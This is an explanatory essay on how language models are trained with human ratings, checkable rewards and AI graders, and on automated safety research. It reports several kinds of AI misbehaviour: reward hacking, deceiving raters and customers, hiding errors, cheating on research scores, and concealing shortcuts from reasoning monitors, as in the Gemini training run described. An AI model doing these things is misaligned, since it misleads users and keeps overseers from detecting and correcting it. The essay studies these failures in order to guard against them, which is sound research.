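Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators often can't check a long document either. This is true of some raters, but the original paper presented the setup as ordinary RLHF and didn't mention the shortened passages. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, and the problem was milder in the programming task, where roughly a third of the prompts were cut short. The 2024 results are still good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a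 model that training has rewarded for persuasion, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs.

Neither side disputes that the incentive exists. Chandna and colleagues write that it has already affected products trained on user feedback. Users rate answers quickly and for their own reasons, whereas paid raters usually have instructions and more time, so their labels can differ a lot in fidelity.

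### When training removes the warning sign

In October 2026, Google reported a similar problem in the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Developers read this reasoning to look for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model might write a program that passes its tests because it contains the expected outputs instead of computing them.

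Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the written reasoning. Discussion of shortcuts, measured by terms related to hacking, fell by 61% during training, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

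A developer who monitored only the model's words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent. If the total rose by 26% to 126, about 46 would be silent, roughly four times as many as before. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so most of the 61% drop in terminology probably came from the model using fewer such words when it mentioned shortcuts, not from shortcuts becoming completely silent.

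In a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. But this is one small run, and the measures of hacking are indirect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

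The words were useful evidence of shortcuts as long as nothing in training depended on them. A court can usually give more weight to a well-observed signal without making it less informative, but a developer who puts a signal into the reward may lose it as a way to check the model.

### Feedback after the consequences

If people overrate answers because they can't foresee the results, one remedy is to ask for their rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that help people choose products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot can see a table of each product's features, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer has it. The chatbot can admit this, or get a better rating by claiming that one does.

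Liang and colleagues first trained chatbots on end-of-conversation ratings from a larger language model playing the customer. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. During training, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. This repeats the main pattern from Wen and colleagues without the same flaw, because the chatbot had the information it needed to be honest. But an AI model provided the feedback, and the task made it easy to benefit from a false claim.

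They then trained other chatbots on *hindsight* ratings, which the simulated customer gave the conversation only after making a decision and learning whether the product met the requirement. Both satisfaction and utility rose.

The researchers tested one chatbot of each kind with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Everyone rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. Buyers then found out whether the product had the feature they needed, and participants rated the chatbot again.

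| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the chatbots apart at the end of the conversation, so a company that compared immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate ratings. A developer therefore can't measure the fidelity of a label once and assume that it will hold for every model trained on that label.

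A language model can simulate the consequences of a customer's choice, so the method doesn't require anyone to live with bad advice. The simulator is given the situation and the choice, but not the conversation. Its forecasts may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make them rosier by exaggerating, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it has no incentive to distort them. However, the chatbot could gain by steering customers toward choices the simulator is too optimistic about, so the simulator's errors can still do harm.

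Hindsight can also bring back the selective-labels problem. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer whom the chatbot had talked out of a suitable product never learned about the mistake. Liang and colleagues also tried training with full information about the outcome, which is available in a simulation but often isn't in real life.

A television's resolution is easy to look up, but the consequences of medical or financial advice may take years to appear and have several causes. A false historical claim may never have any consequence that the user notices. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. The remedy works best where the outcome is easy to observe but comes too late to affect an immediate rating.

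### Modeling what evaluators believe

Another remedy is to keep the mistaken ratings but interpret them in light of what the evaluator believed, which requires the developer to know how the evaluator was wrong. In the robot example, if the developer knows the evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, they can infer from the positive rating that the evaluator values grasping. They can then reward actual grasping instead of the pose that looked like it.

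Lang and colleagues worked out when this can recover the true return. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, some possibilities may remain, because two sets of values can produce identical ratings. Suppose the developer knows that the evaluator sees an empty log and assumes an 80% chance of success. The ratings reveal that the log is worth 0.8. If a is the value of a hidden success and b the value of a hidden failure, then

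0.8 × a + 0.2 × b = 0.8.

The sensible solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which makes the hiding policy worth 0.5. But a = 0.75 and b = 1 fits just as well and makes the policy worth 0.875, even though a failure is then worth more than a success. More ratings of empty logs can't rule out this second solution. Lang and colleagues call what the ratings leave undetermined the *ambiguity*, and they prove that the comparisons determine the true return, up to a constant, exactly when there is no ambiguity.

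Assuming that a success is worth the same whether or not it appears in the log removes the ambiguity in this case. Then a must be 1, the value of a visible success, and b must be 0. The developer can now give the hiding policy its true value of 0.5, and training will favor the open policy.

In four simulated cases, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounted for the evaluators' known beliefs. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the other version found it in three cases. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. In the fourth case, ambiguity did remain, and the agent still hid its errors.

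Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the developer's model of the evaluator lead to only small errors in the recovered return. Suppose raters saw only empty logs, worth 0.8, and visible failures, worth 0. A developer who assumed a 70% instead of 80% chance of success behind an empty log would calculate the value of a success as 0.8 / 0.7, or 1.14, instead of 1.

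Nobody could write down an evaluator's belief about every possible sequence of events on a computer, so Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether the installation worked or the ball was in the hand. They also assume that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its features. A belief is then a short list of how strongly each feature seems present. The ratings determine the true return if the beliefs they reflect are varied enough to separate every combination of features that can occur.

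A developer doesn't know the evaluator's exact list of features either. Lang and Forré prove that a larger list can replace it if each of the evaluator's features is a weighted sum of features on the larger list, in a way that also matches the evaluator's beliefs. The ratings must still leave no ambiguity for the larger list, which is harder to achieve as the list grows because there are more values to determine. They suggest taking the list from the internal representations of a large language model, where other researchers have found many interpretable features, but the proposal is purely theoretical.

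Belief modeling also requires knowing what the agent really did. Learning that an evaluator values correct proofs doesn't help to reward them without a way to tell a correct proof from one that is only convincing. To check an installation, the developer can inspect the computer. For harder tasks, Lang and Forré's approach relies on the language model's representations to capture features that the evaluator can't judge. Lang and colleagues suggest asking the agent what it did, but in 2024 they described getting reliable answers as an unsolved problem.

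Evaluators' beliefs can also change during training. Someone who discovers that an agent has been suppressing its error messages will stop treating an empty log as a sign of success. If the developer's model still uses an 80% chance of success, it will wrongly attribute the lower ratings that follow to the evaluator's values instead of a loss of trust.

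## Rewards that can be checked and rewards that cannot

Developers can avoid some of the problems with human ratings by having a program check answers. The program can run tests on a piece of code or compare the answer to a math problem with a known solution. Scores like these are called *verifiable rewards*. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide to training models on a few graphics processors, distinguishes them from RLHF, where a learned judge scores the answers instead of a program.

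In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) call a task verifiable if answers can be measured against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with creativity. These definitions leave out tasks that have a right answer nobody can look up. For example, a proposed experiment would either work or not, but a developer cannot compute which during training. Ratings on such tasks can be badly wrong, and they are the hardest ratings to replace with a check.

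### How two systems combine their rewards

Most developers need both kinds of reward, because people ask AI models for essays and advice as well as code. The Chinese company StepFun combined both in training two open models, Step 3.5 Flash and STEP3-VL. The table lists the sources of reward in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on the larger model.

| Task | What scores the answer |
|---|---|
| Code, logic, following instructions | A program with fixed rules |
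| Science and math | A language model that checks the answer |
| Open-ended questions | A learned judge that compares the answer with a reference answer |
| Web search | A language model that looks for the right names and facts |
| Research reports | A language model that applies a rubric, or list of criteria |

For open-ended questions, the judge reasons in writing and then estimates the chance that the new answer is better than the reference. StepFun converts this estimate into a reward and subtracts a penalty for length. An answer with invented citations, overconfident claims or mixed languages gets zero reward, regardless of the judge's estimate.

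StepFun also trains a second model that lowers the judge's training reward when the judge picks the better answer for bad reasons. In a test over 200 training steps, adding this model improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. For research reports, the grader originally marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle mark often differed from experts' judgments, so StepFun converts all three marks to yes or no.

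The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model that also handles images. StepFun trained it for 600 rounds on questions with checkable answers, then for 300 rounds on questions chosen because they had no checkable answers. The final 500 rounds returned to checkable questions and taught the model to combine several attempts at a problem.

Each question in the first two stages received one kind of reward, so the balance depended on how much training each kind got. Each round used 512 questions, with 16 answers per question in the first stage and 8 in the second. In total, about 4.9 million answers received checkable rewards and 1.2 million received learned ones, a ratio of about four to one. *Step 3.5 Flash* has a more even split. Each round of sampling draws 4,096 answers to reasoning tasks, 4,096 to preference tasks and 1,024 to tool-use tasks.

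### A passed check is a label

Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that gives the number of days in a month, and tests it on January, April and February 2023. A program that returns 28 for every February passes all three tests, and so does one that contains only the three expected answers. The developer can be certain that both programs passed, but the target is a correct program, and neither is correct. The word "verifiable" therefore describes the label, which is whether a program passed the tests.

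Checks also reject right answers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied problems whose answers are equations, sets or matrices, which people can write in many equivalent ways. They collected 168 cases in which a popular rule-based checker and a language model disagreed about whether an answer was right. People reviewed each case and found that the language model was right in 94% of them. This doesn't give either checker's overall error rate, because the sample excludes every case in which both made the same mistake. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that replacing a rule-based checker with language models on science and math tasks improved results by an average of 2.0%.

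The format of a question can also weaken the link between label and target. Multiple-choice answers are easy to check, but a model can work backward from the options. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of math and engineering questions, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and the score of Qwen3-235B, an open model, from 69.3% to 55.6%. Some drop is natural, since choosing an answer is easier than producing one. But a developer who rewards a model for choosing the right letter will overestimate how well training has taught it to derive results.

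To guard against bad labels for STEP3-VL, StepFun had a language model check each question four times and kept only the questions on which all four verdicts agreed. This removes questions that the checker judges inconsistently, but keeps any that it gets wrong every time. It also narrows coverage, because the model trains only on problems whose answers are easy to confirm.

### The multitask model

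If checks are more reliable than ratings, should they get more weight in training? Economists have studied a version of this question. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

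The model works as follows:

1. A worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one.
2. The employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for each unit of the measured result.
3. Effort has a personal cost to the worker. People do some work willingly for a fixed salary, but beyond a certain point each extra hour is a burden. If the tasks compete for time and attention, working harder on one makes the other more burdensome.
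4. The worker increases effort on each task until another hour costs as much as it earns.
5. The employer, who knows how the worker will respond, chooses the bonus.

Suppose a teacher spends *t* hours a week preparing students for a test and *u* hours teaching them to reason, and the personal cost is

½*t*² + ½*u*² + ½*tu* − 6(*t* + *u*).

The third term makes the tasks compete, and the last one represents the teacher's willingness to do some work anyway. With a bonus of *b* for each hour's worth of test results, step 4 gives two equations:

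*t* + ½*u* − 6 = *b*

*u* + ½*t* − 6 = 0.

Their solution is *t* = 4 + 4*b*/3 and *u* = 4 − 2*b*/3, so each extra hour of test preparation takes half an hour from teaching students to reason. Suppose an hour of test preparation is worth 3 to the school and an hour of teaching students to reason is worth 9.

| Bonus | Hours on test preparation | Hours on reasoning | Total value to the school |
|---|---|---|---|
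| 0 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 45 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 42 |

The largest bonus doubles the measured result and lowers the total value by an eighth. The school would also have to pay for it.

When the second task can't be measured at all, the general formula for the best bonus is

*b* = (*V* − *kW*) / (1 + *rms*²).

Here *V* and *W* are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *k* is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained. In the denominator, *s*² is the amount of random noise in the measurement, *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk, and *m* is a positive number that depends on the cost of effort. In the example, *V* − *kW* is 3 − ½ × 9, or −1.5, so any positive bonus makes things worse. If an hour of reasoning were worth only 4, the best bonus with a perfect measurement would be 1, still below the 3 that an extra measured hour is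 worth.

Because of the denominator, the bonus shrinks as the measurement gets noisier, much as it would if it were weighted by observability. But the numerator can reduce the bonus to zero even if the measurement is perfect, because the right incentive for one task also depends on how well the employer can measure the other tasks.

If *k* is negative, work on either task makes the other easier. For example, test preparation might teach students to read questions carefully, which would make it easier to teach them to reason. With *k* at −½ and no noise, the best bonus in the example would be 7.5, more than the test results alone are worth.

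The RLHF training formula has a similar structure to the model of a worker paid a bonus. The weight on the reward corresponds to the bonus, and the distance penalty corresponds to the cost of effort. Nothing in the formula corresponds to the worker's dislike of risk, and random noise in the reward mostly averages out over many answers. That leaves *k*, which here is how much the changes that improve checkable answers make other answers worse or better. The sign of *k* has to be determined by experiment.

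### Believing a score and rewarding it

Giving more weight to well-observed outputs can therefore change either what a person believes or how a model behaves. A judge who relies more on a failure-to-appear score changes their opinion about the defendant without changing the defendant's behavior. A developer who puts more weight on unit tests changes the model's behavior, including behavior that the tests don't cover.

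A measurement can deserve a lot of trust but little weight in a reward, or the reverse. The school in the example measures test results perfectly, so it should fully believe them, but it shouldn't pay teachers for them. Suppose an inspector also visits a few lessons at random and gives a rough but unbiased opinion of how well the students reason. One visit reveals little about a particular teacher, so the school shouldn't put much faith in it. But a bonus based on these visits could still do more good than one based on the tests, because it would reward the work that matters most.

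Developers can also make one reward depend on another instead of adding the two. Suppose a search agent earns 1 point for a correct answer and up to 1 more for searching well. If it answers correctly half the time and averages 0.4 for its searches, its average reward is 0.9. If it answers correctly only 30% of the time but averages 0.8 for its searches, its average reward is 1.1, so training favors the less accurate behavior. Verma recommends a correctness gate for cases like this. In its simplest form, the points for searching count only if the answer is right. If search quality is the same for right and wrong answers, the average rewards become 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.70 and 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54, so training favors the more accurate behavior.

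StepFun's rule about invented citations works similarly. A developer can check whether a source exists, but not whether an essay is insightful. Under the rule, a failed check overrides the learned judge's score, so the model can't make up for a false citation by writing well, and it gains nothing by adding more real citations than the judge rewards.

### When a cheap grader is good enough

Rubrics extend this approach to tasks such as medical advice, where a good answer has many parts and no program can recognize them. Experts write the criteria and give each a weight, which is negative for things an answer should avoid. A language model decides which criteria the answer meets. The reward is the total weight of those criteria, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

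Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about medication and −4 for suggesting a dangerous dose. An answer that advises emergency care and suggests the dangerous dose gets (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125. If the grader misses the dose, the answer gets 5/8, or 0.625.

Better graders should make fewer such mistakes, but they cost more. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested how much the extra accuracy matters. They screened 52 language models as graders and chose 12 to supply rewards for training open Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from medicine, law and finance. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) scored the trained models' answers to new questions and also served as the reference for measuring each grader's accuracy.

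Gemma 4 26B, an open model, was one of the best graders and among the cheapest, at about $0.45 per thousand medical tasks compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over all three fields, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with Gemma scored 1 point out of 100 below the one trained with the best grader in each setting, and achieved 95% of the improvement possible with the best grader. The average gap was 2.7 points when the grader was instead the cheapest one that agreed with the reference at least 80% of the time. On one set of medical questions, that choice led to a gap of 6.2 points and less than half of the possible improvement.

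A grader's agreement with the reference partly predicted how well the trained model would do, especially when the grader was very weak, but it didn't reliably identify the best grader. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a grader accepts criteria an answer doesn't meet or rejects criteria the answer meets. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 of 0.76 and produced one of the best trained models. Qwen3 8B had almost the same F1 when it graded its own answers during training, but it performed worse after training than before. The smallest model fell well below its starting score when it was trained with a grader whose F1 was 0.54.

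These results support a narrower claim than the one in the title. Nobody trained a model with the three expensive graders, so "good enough" means close to the best of the graders tested. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, and they didn't systematically repeat the training runs behind each comparison. Two human experts reviewed 50 of Claude's medical verdicts and found no errors, but a grader that errs 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of passing such a review.

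The three reference models might also share a bias with the cheap graders. If they all overrate long, confident answers, a model that learned to write such answers would look better on every measure in the study. Plesner and colleagues say they did not run a dedicated test for biases that training could exploit.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

The kind of error a grader makes can matter far more than how often it makes one. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly in 0.1% of attempts. In another 1%, it gives a wrong answer supported by a convincing but irrelevant quotation. The rest of its answers are plainly wrong. One grader misjudges 20% of answers, at random and independently each time. Another grader's only mistake is that it always accepts the answers with the irrelevant quotation.

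The table shows what happens if training reaches the best policy for each grader. It uses the penalty formula and τ = 0.05 from the installation example.

| Grader | Answers misjudged before training | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 20% | 99% |
| Accepts the quotation | 1% | 9% |

If the grader makes random errors, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2, so training still makes correct answers more common, but more slowly. With the other grader, correct answers and answers containing a misleading quotation both earn 1. Training makes both more common but keeps the ratio at one correct answer to ten with the quotation, so about 91% of the final answers contain it. A developer who compared the two graders before training would choose the second, which does more damage.

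Actual training would seldom find a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, so the noisy grader would do less well than it does in the table. Still, experiments with random errors support the general point. Plesner and colleagues describe an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, that reversed the results of coding tests at random. Models trained with up to 20% of results reversed scored within about 1 point of those trained on correct results.

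In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that one Qwen model improved at math even when its rewards were purely random. Later researchers attributed this to a side effect of the training algorithm and to test questions the model had already seen. Some of a model's improvement may therefore have little to do with its grader. This makes studies of noisy rewards harder to interpret and is a reason for caution about any study that tests only one family of models.

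Graders make systematic errors, such as favoring long answers, answers in a certain position and answers they wrote themselves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models to imitate a larger one that stood in for human judgment. As they optimized answers against the imitation, its score kept rising, but the larger model's score rose and then fell. Yixin Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that trained models can exploit the biases of the judges that supply their rewards. Programs that compute rewards can have the same weakness. Verma describes a run in which a computed reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

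To catch such errors, a developer has to keep checking answers during training with something that doesn't share the grader's bias. Another language model may not be enough, because Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of true labels an evaluator needs.

### Does progress on checkable tasks carry over?

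In the multitask model, strong incentives on the measured task are safe when they also improve performance on the unmeasured one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, training on verifiable tasks has not brought equal progress on open-ended ones, though it may have brought some.

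Skills carry over between different kinds of checkable task. Aggarwal and colleagues trained four small models on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects. The models improved by 7.5% to 17.5% on a math competition with numerical answers and by 12% to 25% on multiple-choice science questions. The training seems to have improved their reasoning rather than just their ability to write answers in one format.

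The same team also tested a way to extend training from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. They first used verifiable rewards, on problems with known answers, to train a language model as a judge that reasons about which answers are better. They then used its judgments to reward a second model, including on instruction-following tasks that have no right answer. The second model did better on both checkable and uncheckable tasks than models trained with a conventional reward model or with rule-based checks.

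This is encouraging because the judge learned from labels that don't depend on human impressions. But the evidence is weaker for the open-ended tasks than for math. Without a check, researchers have to measure success with another judge, and a trained model can score well with both judges if they share a bias. Whether a response follows an instruction is also fairly easy to see, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks on which even experts struggle to recognize a good answer.

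### AI systems as safety researchers

AI safety research includes some tasks with rewards that can be checked and others without them. In August 2026, two groups of researchers working with the AI company Anthropic tested models on these tasks and got very different results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of bad behavior that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the behavior out of a small open model. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

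The researchers tried to make the score hard to game. Each behavior had three to five benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions. The overall score was a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and then takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap to perfect behavior on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0%, compared with 60% under an ordinary average, so an agent couldn't score well by neglecting a benchmark. The researchers also kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents. When they let agents optimize only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

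On all ten behaviors, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose ideas for seven of the behaviors. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception the best AI method closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. They don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

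The study also contains a possible example of the harm that the multitask model predicts. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, which they defined as a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten of the reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but no drop was large enough for a method to be rejected. All ten scores are unlikely to have fallen by chance, even though the models answered the same test questions.

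The researchers confirmed that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 methods, in most cases by retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods reported in the study involved cheating. A similar project at the research organization Arcadia Impact had more trouble. The post *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which covers three of its runs, reports that agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and that the scores often failed to reflect the intent of the task. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled changes, and researchers who read them often came away with a mistaken impression.

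The other group, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), studied a task with no benchmark score to improve. In *TASTE*, they asked whether models can tell which of two proposals for safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and the removal of scores that researchers weren't confident about. The group then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

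The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so its true agreement rate may be anywhere from barely better than guessing to fairly close to the human figure. It agreed on 69% of the pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Most other models, including some that lead on practical tasks, were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

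Newer models have not closed the gap. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and that other recent models scored near chance. A score somewhat below 50% on 92 pairs is compatible with guessing, so it doesn't show that the model prefers bad proposals.

The labels in TASTE record which proposals researchers preferred, while the target is which research would turn out to be more useful. Nobody knows that because nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagrees with the experts could occasionally be right. Baig and colleagues made the labels more consistent by removing the pairs that experts found hard to separate, but those may include many of the decisions a research group would most want help with.

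*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness when AI agents wrote proposals instead of judging them. It compared more than 90,000 AI proposals in four areas of computer science with the work that human researchers later published, and the AI proposals fell well short. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, the AI ones came closest to the human papers in presentation, the quality a rater can see at once, and were furthest behind in expected success.

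These studies differ in how much feedback the models received, so they don't simply show that AI is good at checkable research and bad at the rest. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues didn't need to know in advance which idea was best, because they could try about 150 and keep whichever scored highest. Starting them from a human expert's idea made no difference to their results. In TASTE, a model has to choose without trying anything. A good measurement can make up for a model's lack of judgment, which becomes apparent when there is no measurement.

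This matters if companies rely on AI systems to establish that later systems are safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could lead people to believe a dangerous system is safe even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work. A post of the same name explains that the results would share assumptions and methods, and the agents producing them would share training data and even weights, so their mistakes would tend to coincide. If a safety argument rests on five findings, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000 if the errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if the correctness of all five depends entirely on one shared assumption.
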